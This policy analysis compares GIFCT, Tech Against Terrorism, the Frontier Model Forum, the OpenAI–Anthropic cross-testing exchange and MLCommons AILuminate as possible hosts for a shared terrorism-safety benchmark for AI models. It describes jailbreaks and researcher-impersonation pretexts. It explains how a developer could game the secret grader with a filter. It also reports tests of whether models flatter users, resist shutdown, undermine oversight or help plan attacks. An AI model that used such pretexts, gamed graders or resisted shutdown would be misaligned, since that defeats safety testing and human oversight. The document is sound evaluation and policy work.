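AI developers could use such a system with little change. After an attack, an alert would prompt each company to check whether the attacker had an account and what its model had told the attacker. GIFCT does not report that its AI members do this. A task force could also send an alert when a tester finds that a model gives complete instructions for a mass killing, since other models may have the same weakness. Requiring a board vote for this second kind of alert would be a mistake, because board members might be voting on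 a warning about their own company's product.

### The move into AI

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. Five of the 39 members offered AI services at the end of that year, but the annual report does not name them or list the whole membership. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube's parent company, Google, also develop AI models.

OpenAI was probably not an active member of GIFCT in 2025. It was not among the seven companies that joined that year, and it is not listed as a participant in GIFCT's 2025 working groups, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are. This doesn't rule out that OpenAI joined earlier or later.

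One of those groups studied AI, and GIFCT (2025) published its findings in December. The group listed nine threats under three headings. The first four concern attacks: finding out about weapons or tactics, planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, preparing attacks and cyberattacks, and rehearsing in virtual reality. The next four concern radicalisation, including mass-produced propaganda and chatbots that imitate extremists and build an emotional bond with the user. The ninth is using AI to identify people who might be open to recruitment.

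The group then placed the threats on a matrix of likelihood and impact. It judged an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons less likely than the other kinds but more damaging, and recruitment less common than radicalisation or attack planning. The scores are informed opinion, based on the participants' expertise, their discussions and evidence from past attacks and foiled plots. Some of that evidence is thin. For example, the group lists the New Orleans attack of January 2025 among those in which AI reportedly helped with planning, but it cites a BBC article about the attacker's smart glasses.

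A matrix like this could help a task force decide how many prompts to write on each subject and how heavily to weight them. It could not replace a detailed taxonomy, because GIFCT lists "knowledge on weapons or tactics" as a single threat. That category covers both knives and explosives, which models treated very differently in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

The working group came closest to a shared test in its plans for an online knowledge hub, which it described as a near-term goal. Members would build and test scenarios together, to drive "consistent evaluation comparisons" and common safeguards "across model builders". The group had reason to want this, since it found that the quality of red teaming "varies drastically" and that small AI companies often lack the resources to do it.

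Almost a year later there is no public sign of the scenarios. GIFCT launched a members' portal, Compass, in 2025, with more than 160 resources such as guidebooks and intelligence bulletins. In February, *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) announced working groups for 2026 on sharing signals between platforms, gaming and young people, and terrorist financing, but none on AI. *Bridging Sectors* (Fink and Lebsack, 2026), which set out the forum's work in August, discussed hashes, alerts and human rights but mentioned no test of AI models. The members may be testing scenarios in private, but customers and governments could not use the results without seeing them.

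### Why hashes do not work on a model's answers

Hash matching depends on people reposting the same file, as they did with the Christchurch video and still do with a bomb-making manual that supporters pass around as a PDF. A language model composes a new answer each time, so two users who ask the same dangerous question may get the same instructions in different words and order. An exact hash changes completely when a single character changes. More tolerant methods can recognise a text with a few edits, but they rely on shared wording and would miss a thorough paraphrase. A developer who hashed one harmful answer would rarely see a match, even if the model gave the same help every day.

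A database of harmful answers also would not show a developer what to fix. A platform can delete a known video, but a developer has to change how the model responds to a whole class of requests, including many that nobody has yet made.

Hashes still have some uses for AI companies. A company could check the files users upload to its chatbot and recognise a known propaganda image that somebody wants translated or improved. It would recognise few manifestos or manuals, because the database covers only about 200 texts. A task force could also hash parts of the test itself, because those parts are fixed. Anthropic seems to have found little use for the database so far. At the end of 2025, GIFCT did not list it among the companies connected to the database or in the process of connecting.

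In 2025 the investigators' group at GIFCT drew up a new non-disclosure agreement so that members could exchange information other than hashes. The agreement was written for investigators who follow suspects across platforms, but AI developers would need similar legal protection to share prompts and examples of failures. GIFCT's lawyers have already done some of that work.

### Secrecy, bias and "content cartels"

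The best-known criticism of GIFCT comes from the legal scholar evelyn douek. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), she used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She accepted that companies sometimes need to cooperate, but objected that such arrangements add to the power of the largest companies and make it harder to hold any of them to account. If one platform wrongly removes a film, its maker can go to another, but a mistake in a shared database may lead every platform that uses it to remove the film.

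GIFCT replies that a hash match does not trigger automatic removal, because each member reviews its own matches and applies its own policy. This is an important difference from a shared blacklist. But a small company with few moderators may simply trust the label that a large company attached. The annual report gives no figures for how many files members removed after a match or how many users won appeals, so outsiders cannot tell how often members decide for themselves.

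They can't inspect the database either. Only GIFCT and members who have signed an information-sharing agreement have access, and a hash does not reveal what the file showed. Sometimes even the company that added the hash can no longer check it, because it has deleted the original under its privacy rules. GIFCT has responded by publishing its taxonomy and a yearly breakdown of labels, and by letting members comment on one another's hashes. Most comments agree with the label, but they cover only about 2 per cent of hashes, so the accuracy of the rest must largely be taken on trust.

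The database was also biased towards one kind of terrorism at first, because it accepted only material from groups and people on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The companies chose that list because governments had agreed on it, but it left out white supremacists. GIFCT added videos by attackers of any ideology in 2019, and it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda after a review in 2021.

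It is difficult to say how far this has corrected the balance. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, account for 56 per cent of the hashes labelled with a particular attack. But attack-labelled hashes make up only 13 per cent of the database, and GIFCT breaks down the rest by behaviour, not ideology. A shared AI test could avoid this problem by writing the same requests in the voices of users with different ideologies and publishing the scores for each ideology.

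Critics also worry about government influence. By Fink and Saltman's own account, government pressure led to the forum's creation, and governments have advised it since 2020. If officials can persuade companies to remove speech that the government could not lawfully ban, users lose the protection of the courts. GIFCT answers that governments have no seats on the board. Its rules reserve the advisory committee's chair and a majority of its seats for people from outside government. Any government on the committee must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect rights online.

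In mid-November 2026, however, the governance page listed three civil society members, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. The list may have been incomplete, since it did not name the chair or vice-chairs. GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council on 18 November, so the balance may already have changed.

Some of these objections apply less to a test than to a removal database. A test does not delete anyone's work, and a developer can accept a low score if it thinks the grading rule is wrong. But if the main developers agreed on what their models should refuse, a historian or bomb-disposal trainer turned away by one model would be turned away by the others too. The task force would then be close to what douek describes. Testing for over-refusal would help, as would letting outside reviewers see the grading rules and a sample of the graded answers.

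### Which would make the better host

GIFCT has the stronger case on membership because Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google already take part in its work, whereas no developer is known to have accepted Tech Against Terrorism's offer of July 2026. GIFCT's working groups also include outsiders, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

The membership criteria, however, suit platforms better than model developers. A laboratory that only publishes open-weight models has no user posts to report and no takedowns to count, so it might struggle to qualify. Some of the weakest results in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot came from companies of this kind, and a task force would need to include them. GIFCT would probably have to create a separate membership for testing.

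Tech Against Terrorism is more independent than GIFCT, despite its government backers, its paid partnerships with technology companies and Hadley's work for an AI consultancy. Disclosure, rules on outside work and an independent check on the grading could contain most of those conflicts. GIFCT's conflict lies in its board, where Meta, Microsoft and Google's YouTube hold three of the five seats. These companies also help to fund GIFCT, and Meta, Microsoft and Google would all have models in the test. They could have a say in the pass mark, the notice period and the publication of their own results and those of Anthropic, which has no seat. Nothing suggests that they have abused their position, but a competitor with a bad score would have good reason to complain. GIFCT could address this only by putting the test under a separate board with its own funding.

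Tech Against Terrorism is also further ahead technically because it already has a working benchmark. The grading and the pass rule need correcting, but that would be quicker than building a new test at GIFCT. GIFCT's strengths are in handling sensitive material. It has run a restricted database for years, has legal agreements with its members, and can reach them within hours of an attack. In October 2026, GIFCT also reported on its *News* page additions to the Repository of Extremist Aligned Documents, a restricted-access library of extremists' own writings. Deciding who may read such documents is much like deciding who may see a hidden prompt.

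Tech Against Terrorism would therefore be better suited to writing and running the test, provided that somebody else oversees it. GIFCT would be more useful for recruiting developers and passing on urgent warnings. The two have divided work before. In 2020, Tech Against Terrorism mentored Discord and Mailchimp before they joined the forum, according to GIFCT (2020). GIFCT has since moved that kind of support in-house, so a partnership would need new terms, starting with who owns the prompts and who may publish the scores.

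## Developers warning and testing each other: the Frontier Model Forum and the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all take part in GIFCT's work, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit made up of AI developers whose other members are Amazon and OpenAI. The six companies use the Forum to warn one another privately about weaknesses in their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by testing each other's models and publishing the results. Neither arrangement has an outside host, so both are evidence of what developers will voluntarily tell their competitors.

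### What the Forum's agreement covers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and by March 2025 all its members had signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), its staff spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and how to protect them legally, including under competition law. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a weakness apparently does not have to share it.

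The agreement covers three categories of information. The Forum's examples do not mention terrorism, so the last column of this table is an inference from its definitions.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Terrorism findings that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | A trick that gets a model to help plan an attack |
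| Threats | People who try to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods | A group that is trying to defeat a model's safeguards |
| Capabilities of concern | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own | Help with a chemical weapon, but probably not with a rifle |

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, often by wording a request cleverly. Many jailbreaks work on any subject, so a warning from a biological weapons test could also help a developer fix a gap in its terrorism safeguards. But in many of the failures in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models answered plain questions about knives or firearms without a jailbreak, and it is doubtful whether members would treat that as an exploitable flaw. A user falsely claiming to be a researcher falls somewhere between a plain question and a jailbreak.

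The Forum uses "threats" to mean only threats to the models themselves, such as theft or manipulation. The term does not cover a man who asks a chatbot which entrance of a synagogue has no guard, because he is a threat to the worshippers but has not attacked the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's fullest account of the agreement, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), calls the scope "deliberately narrow". The Forum argues that companies share more, and more usefully, when the subject is well defined and the information goes to the teams who build the technical fixes. The agreement therefore probably doesn't cover terrorism by ordinary means unless a jailbreak is involved. The dangerous capabilities listed in its definitions are only examples, so others could qualify, but a member's lawyers would have to accept that a car bomb counts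 as "large-scale harm to society". The members could remove the doubt by adding terrorism to the list.

### How a warning reaches the other members

Before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers to hear about work published by people in similar jobs at other companies, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Members now have a private channel with legal and technical protections for confidential material. The Forum does not explain in its public accounts how quickly a warning must go out, whether all six companies receive every warning, or whether anyone checks that the recipients have fixed the fault.

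The agreement is more specific about what recipients may do with the information, allowing nine kinds of use, all connected with safety and security. These include improving safeguards, detecting misuse and designing evaluations such as automated benchmarks and red teaming. The six companies therefore already have a legal basis for building tests from one another's discoveries.

Recipients are also permitted to generate synthetic data from what they learn and use it to train their models to close known gaps. That is a sensible way to deal with a jailbreak, but it would spoil a shared terrorism benchmark if a member had circulated the hidden prompts. A task force that used this channel would have to restrict it to faults that members wanted fixed and keep the test material elsewhere.

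The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It argues for keeping the two apart because companies will share less if joining a private discussion exposes them to a legal duty to report. This separation works for a weakness that a tester finds in a laboratory. But if a company finds a real user planning an attack, the police need to know before its competitors do, so a terrorism task force would need a separate route for such cases.

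### What members have done with the agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), published in February, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gives no number of warnings and describes no case in which a warning led to a fix. GIFCT, by comparison, publishes how many hashes and incidents its members handle each year.

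The update mentioned one product that resembles a shared test, a set of evaluation datasets that the Forum had developed using information from members. The datasets cover cyber and biological risks and are for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A similar dataset on terrorism could test for over-refusal as well as harmful help. The Forum also planned to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. Individual members can contribute tools too. Anthropic, for example, offered the others its work on a classifier for nuclear questions.

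The most specific case to reach the press concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese developers were distilling their models. The article is a weak source, but the problem clearly worries the Forum. Its executive director warned Congress in the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but copying also costs the members money, so their cooperation against it is poor evidence that they would be as quick to share a finding that embarrasses one of them.

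The Forum has also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a step towards a common measure, though it so far covers only cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), raters score a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first counts most and limits the effect of the others. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

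A similar scale for terrorism could help members agree on which failures need an urgent warning, but they would have to choose the baseline carefully. In the cyber version, a jailbreak scores zero for added ability if existing tools or models would serve the attacker equally well. Stripped models answered about nine in ten requests in Tech Against Terrorism's October round, so a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to help plan a shooting might score zero if they were the baseline. The same jailbreak could score highly if the baseline were an ordinary web search, as in the July pilot. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but a busy company would probably deal with it last.

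### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

The Forum's members warn one another in private and do not publish scores. In 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* (2025) dates the testing to June and early July. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

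Terrorism was a small part of the exercise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which used simulated situations to test whether models would flatter users, protect themselves from being shut down or replaced, report wrongdoing or help people do harm. The last category included planning an attack, alongside other crimes. Anthropic also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

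Both companies tested models that were already on sale, using the interfaces (APIs) through which software developers connect their own programs to a model. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that they relaxed some of the safety filters to keep them from interfering with the tests. A model can refuse a dangerous request itself, or a separate filter can block the request or the answer. If the filter acts first, a tester learns nothing about the model. With the filter off, the tester can see how the model behaves on its own, but an ordinary customer may never encounter that behaviour. Anthropic's researchers accepted this because they wanted to find the most worrying things the models might try, not to reproduce everyday use.

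None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), but they differed in how readily they helped with misuse. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. IBTimes UK reports that the models also helped with planning terrorist attacks, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than the testers had expected with clearly harmful requests. Since o3 and o4-mini differed even though both are reasoning models from the same company, a task force could not test one model and assume that the developer's other models were equally safe.

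These findings do not give a failure rate for terrorism comparable to Tech Against Terrorism's, and they describe models without some of their usual protection. Still, they came from a competitor with good reason to look hard for flaws, and they identified a weakness in models that the public was already using. A terrorism test would improve on this by putting each request to the model twice, once with the filters on and once with them off, and reporting both results.

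OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. OpenAI (2025) described it as a substantial improvement in several of the areas tested, including, according to ETCentric's summary, resistance to misuse. The exchange could not confirm this because it did not cover GPT-5. OpenAI also argued that such exchanges help laboratories keep testing their models against new and difficult scenarios. That is probably the best reason to repeat them, because a company's own testers tend to look for problems in the same places.

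### The second round that stalled

OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have carried out a second exchange, but in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that they had come close to agreeing on one. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* (2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* (2026) adds that lawyers for the two companies had discussed the deal earlier in the year and that it excluded unreleased models.

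The reports disagree about what happened next. Mint wrote as though the talks were still under way. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a podcast's summary that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's account is third-hand, but it fits The Information's headline, in which the companies "neared" a deal.

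The proposed terms would have only partly suited a terrorism test. Because they excluded unreleased models, the companies would have found dangerous faults only after the public had access to the models. The promise not to keep data suits such a test better. It makes it harder for a tester to use a competitor's answers for distillation, and it means that neither company builds up a store of dangerous answers. It could also keep the tester's prompts hidden, since prompts sent through a company's API pass through its servers, where the company could otherwise save and study them. But if the two companies later disagreed about a grade, neither would have the answer to check.

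Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail. Testing shows a competitor a model's weaknesses, which harms the developer immediately, while the gain in safety is spread across society. A written warning also creates a legal risk. If a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it of a danger, and somebody is then hurt, the victims' lawyers can show the warning to a court. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable, because a company can avoid this written record by staying out. This is conjecture about the failed deal, but a task force would face the same problem with every fault it reported.

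Musk nevertheless wants much more cross-testing. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* (2026) reports his September proposal that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. He admitted that his competitors had not agreed. The scheme would also be cumbersome. If *n* companies all test one another, each round of models needs *n*(*n* − 1) evaluations, or 56 for eight companies and 72 for nine. If each pair signed its own contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic planned, they would need 28 or 36 contracts. If a single host ran one test for everybody, eight or nine evaluations and as many contracts would be enough.

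### The case for a closed circle

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this work among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a commercial advantage. A small group can also act faster. An engineer who receives a new jailbreak may be able to test and fix it the same day, whereas an academic or a campaigner could do little. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

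These arguments are strongest for a jailbreak that still works and much weaker for a taxonomy, a score or a fault that every company has already fixed. The 2025 exchange also casts doubt on whether companies will be frank only in private, since OpenAI went through with an exercise in which a competitor published unflattering findings about its models. But the two companies did this only once, with models and tests they chose themselves, and the more formal agreement seems to have failed. The Forum also publishes no figures on how long its warnings take, so their speed is hard to assess.

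### Who and what it leaves out

Neither arrangement gives the companies a common measure of safety. A member of the Forum may learn that a jailbreak works on a competitor's model without learning whose model is safer overall. In the exchange, the two companies used different tests. Even if a company runs its own models through the same tests for comparison, those models have an advantage, because their developers have probably been correcting the behaviour that the tests measure.

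The Forum's network also lacks terrorism experts. It is stronger in fields such as cyber security, where large technology companies already employ specialists. An engineer can see that a model has answered a question about avoiding surveillance, but may not know whether the answer would help an experienced group or only repeat what its members already know.

The Forum's members-only sharing also excludes many of the developers who most need help. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two models from Mistral, which is not a member, ranked near the bottom. The developers of Falcon3 and MiniMax are not members either, and the Forum's members might have learned something from those models' good results. The Forum does include Meta, which publishes open-weight models, but a small laboratory that releases a model for anyone to download gets none of the Forum's private warnings. The Forum intends to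 try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That would bring in more of the large developers first, although GIFCT's working group found that small ones were the least able to pay for red teaming.

The public can do little to hold either arrangement to account. The Forum's members decide what to share and do not disclose which faults they have fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more, but they chose the models, the tests and the date of publication. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient about faults because each expects leniency in return. Ehsan warns that such an arrangement could become "mutual certification", which would make it harder for new companies to compete but do little to make models safer.

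### A standards body planned by the same companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new organisation that could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan with FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch the organisation at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

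*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the authority's intended work. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice and accredit independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Their candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so outsiders could have a larger role than they do in the Forum.

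Membership could again be the difficulty. 李 reports that the planners do not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, but could add these companies later if their models become capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argues that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to protect their lead by setting the rules for everyone else. Gomez competes with these laboratories, but his argument is persuasive when the companies that write a standard are also best able to afford it.

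A capability threshold would suit terrorism especially badly, because less capable models can also pose a threat if they answer questions about guns and homemade bombs. The reported plans do not mention terrorism. But if the authority does accredit auditors, it could approve auditors who specialise in terrorism as well as those who specialise in biology or cyber security, and let them test smaller models if the developers volunteer.

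## MLCommons AILuminate: a common test with secret prompts

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests, so nobody could use the results to rank the models. Both companies also take part in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that puts the same prompts to every chatbot. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, runs the benchmark. Developers help to design it, but MLCommons keeps the official prompts and grading software secret from them. Terrorism is a small part of AILuminate, but the project shows how competitors can agree on a test and then let a host run it.

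### How the consortium built it

MLCommons grew out of a group that measured the speed of AI systems. It released a trial version of the safety benchmark, v0.5, in 2024 and the first full version that December. Its partner is the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group, mainly of researchers and engineers, divided the work among eight teams with volunteer leaders. The group made design decisions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions. The group agreed on 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy and suicide. For each category, it defined which answers are acceptable and which are violations. For example, a model may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse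 one.

MLCommons then bought the prompts. It chose six candidates from more than 25 and asked them for full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without a vote. Three suppliers won contracts and each wrote about a third of the prompts, so no single firm's habits dominate the test. The contracts forbid the suppliers to license the same prompts to anyone else. Fifteen volunteers checked whether the prompts were realistic, but each read only 30 to 50, so together they read at most 750.

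Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. The other half imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and might claim to be an AI safety researcher. That pretext also worked well in Tech Against Terrorism's tests.

### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

In June 2026 MLCommons listed Safety v1.0 as the current version, with English and French available and Chinese and Hindi in development. Each language has 24,000 prompts, 2,000 for each hazard. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and a hidden set of 12,000 each, so an honest developer should get similar scores on both. It offers four tests, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out:

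| Test | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to anyone | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

In practice tests, developers can see which answers failed and correct the fault. After the official test, they get only a report of the grades, not a log of the prompts, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. MLCommons also asks developers not to train on the practice prompts.

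When MLCommons tests a closed model, the hidden prompts pass through the servers of the developer or hosting company, which could copy them. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to replace some of the hidden ones, but it can't be sure that nobody has copied them. Open-weight models are easier to test in secret, because whoever runs the test can run the models on its own machines.

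### A panel of graders

AILuminate grades each answer with an ensemble, a group of AI models that judge it together. Some are safety filters that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general-purpose models with grading instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that the grades will favour a developer whose own model is doing the grading. MLCommons trained the ensemble on answers to the practice prompts. Three people had marked each answer as a violation or not, and the majority decided.

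Each grader gives a probability that the answer is safe. MLCommons measures the grader's certainty by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where the sum covers the two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". Using natural logarithms, a grader that is 99 per cent sure has an entropy of 0.06, and one that is 60 per cent sure has 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. MLCommons can make the graders stricter or more lenient by changing how much certainty it requires. For example, it could count a doubtful "safe" as a violation.

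MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses to grade answers or how it combines their ratings, even to its own members. A developer who had the grader could place it between the chatbot and the user, block every answer it marked as a violation, and get a perfect score for a model that was still unsafe.

### How a violation rate becomes a grade

A model's score is the percentage of its answers that the graders mark as violations. Every grade except the highest depends on the ratio of this score to a reference score. To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores.

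MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses the same scale, and its cut-offs imply a reference rate of about 15.4 per cent. The last column applies that rate, but the rate for the ordinary safety test may be different.

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is 15.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 7.7% |
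| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 46.3% and above |

Suppose a model gives 1,200 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. Its score is 10 per cent, which divided by the reference of 15.4 per cent gives a ratio of 0.65, so its grade is Good. If the best small models later improved and the reference fell to 6 per cent, the same model's ratio would rise to 1.67 and its grade would drop to Fair.

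Peter Mattson of Google, one of the working group's three chairs, told AIwire he wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). But a buyer might not expect a model graded "Good" to fail on a fifth of dangerous requests.

The choice of reference greatly affects how strict the standard is. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first English results, in which Google's small open-weight model Gemma 2 9B was graded Very Good, so it had at most half as many violations as the reference. Gemma was small enough to be one of the two reference models, so the other must have had at least twice as many violations. If MLCommons had used the better of the two scores, the standard would have been at least twice as strict.

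Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the graders the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. They argue that this matters less because the reference system is subject to the same bias, but the bias does not cancel out. If the graders caught every violation but also flagged 5 per cent of harmless answers, a model with a true violation rate of 2 per cent would score 6.9 per cent, and a reference with a true rate of 8 per cent would score 12.6 per cent. The ratio between them would rise from 0.25 to 0.55, and the model would be graded Good instead of Very Good.

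The top grade, Excellent, is not measured against a reference, so nothing offsets the graders' mistakes. Even a flawless model could earn it only if the graders wrongly marked no more than one in 1,000 of its answers as unsafe. No model had earned it in either the first safety results or the jailbreak results.

### Where terrorism fits

AILuminate has no separate category for terrorism. Its taxonomy lists terrorism under violent crimes, alongside genocide, murder, kidnapping, assault and cruelty to animals. Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or high-yield explosives, falls under indiscriminate weapons. Terrorists may also make firearms illegally, launder money or hack, all of which count as nonviolent crimes, and some of their propaganda would count as hate.

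MLCommons does not publish how many of the 1,000 hidden prompts on violent crimes concern terrorism. If they were spread evenly over the nine kinds of violence in its list, about 110 would. A model that failed all of these and no others would have an overall violation rate of 0.9 per cent. It would be graded Very Good overall as long as the reference rate was above about 1.8 per cent, and that grade would not show users that the model had failed every terrorism prompt.

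Publishing a separate score for those prompts would not solve the problem. If a model failed 10 per cent of them, sampling error alone would mean that its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 16 per cent. There would also be fewer prompts than the roughly 150 kinds of misuse in Tech Against Terrorism's taxonomy. By contrast, Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark has about 1,010 expert-written prompts across only three domains, one of which is political violence and terrorism. Its graders use a separate rubric for each prompt.

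Applying the grading rule also takes expert knowledge. AILuminate lets a model give general information that anyone could find, unless the user shows malicious intent. It forbids sharing obscure knowledge or assembling public facts into a plan. This is a sensible compromise between grading on uplift and expecting the model to recognise a dangerous user. But an ordinary annotator may not know which facts about explosives are obscure, or when a list of steps has become a workable plan. MLCommons had a similar concern about suicide and commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to mark answers that ordinary annotators might misjudge. It has not reported doing the same for terrorism.

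Graders also record only whether an answer is a violation, so praise for a past attack counts the same as instructions for a new one. MLCommons may adopt a graded scale in the future. It is not currently accepting outside tests, but its testing software, ModelBench, is open source. A terrorism task force could use ModelBench with its own prompts and graders.

### Measuring the drop under attack

MLCommons later built a second benchmark to measure how much less safe a model becomes when a user tries to get round its safeguards. The benchmark tests the model in ordinary use and then under a standard set of attacks, with the same grader marking both sets of answers. MLCommons calls the difference in scores the "Resilience Gap". According to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of 39 models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. Twenty-nine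 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot allows a similar comparison between users who declared a harmful purpose and users who claimed to be researchers. A task force that used such a gap would have to publish both scores alongside it. A model whose failure rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent has a smaller gap than one whose rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent, but is far more dangerous.

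The jailbreak results are anonymous, and MLCommons withholds the text of the attacks. MLCommons warns that the grader's error rates make the benchmark unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed v0.5 as a draft.

### Who pays and who can opt out

MLCommons has the American tax status of a business association and relies on sponsors. Sponsors of AILuminate's first version could choose to include their models in the published results. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft therefore support a scheme that could assess their own products, much as GIFCT's founding companies help to fund GIFCT.

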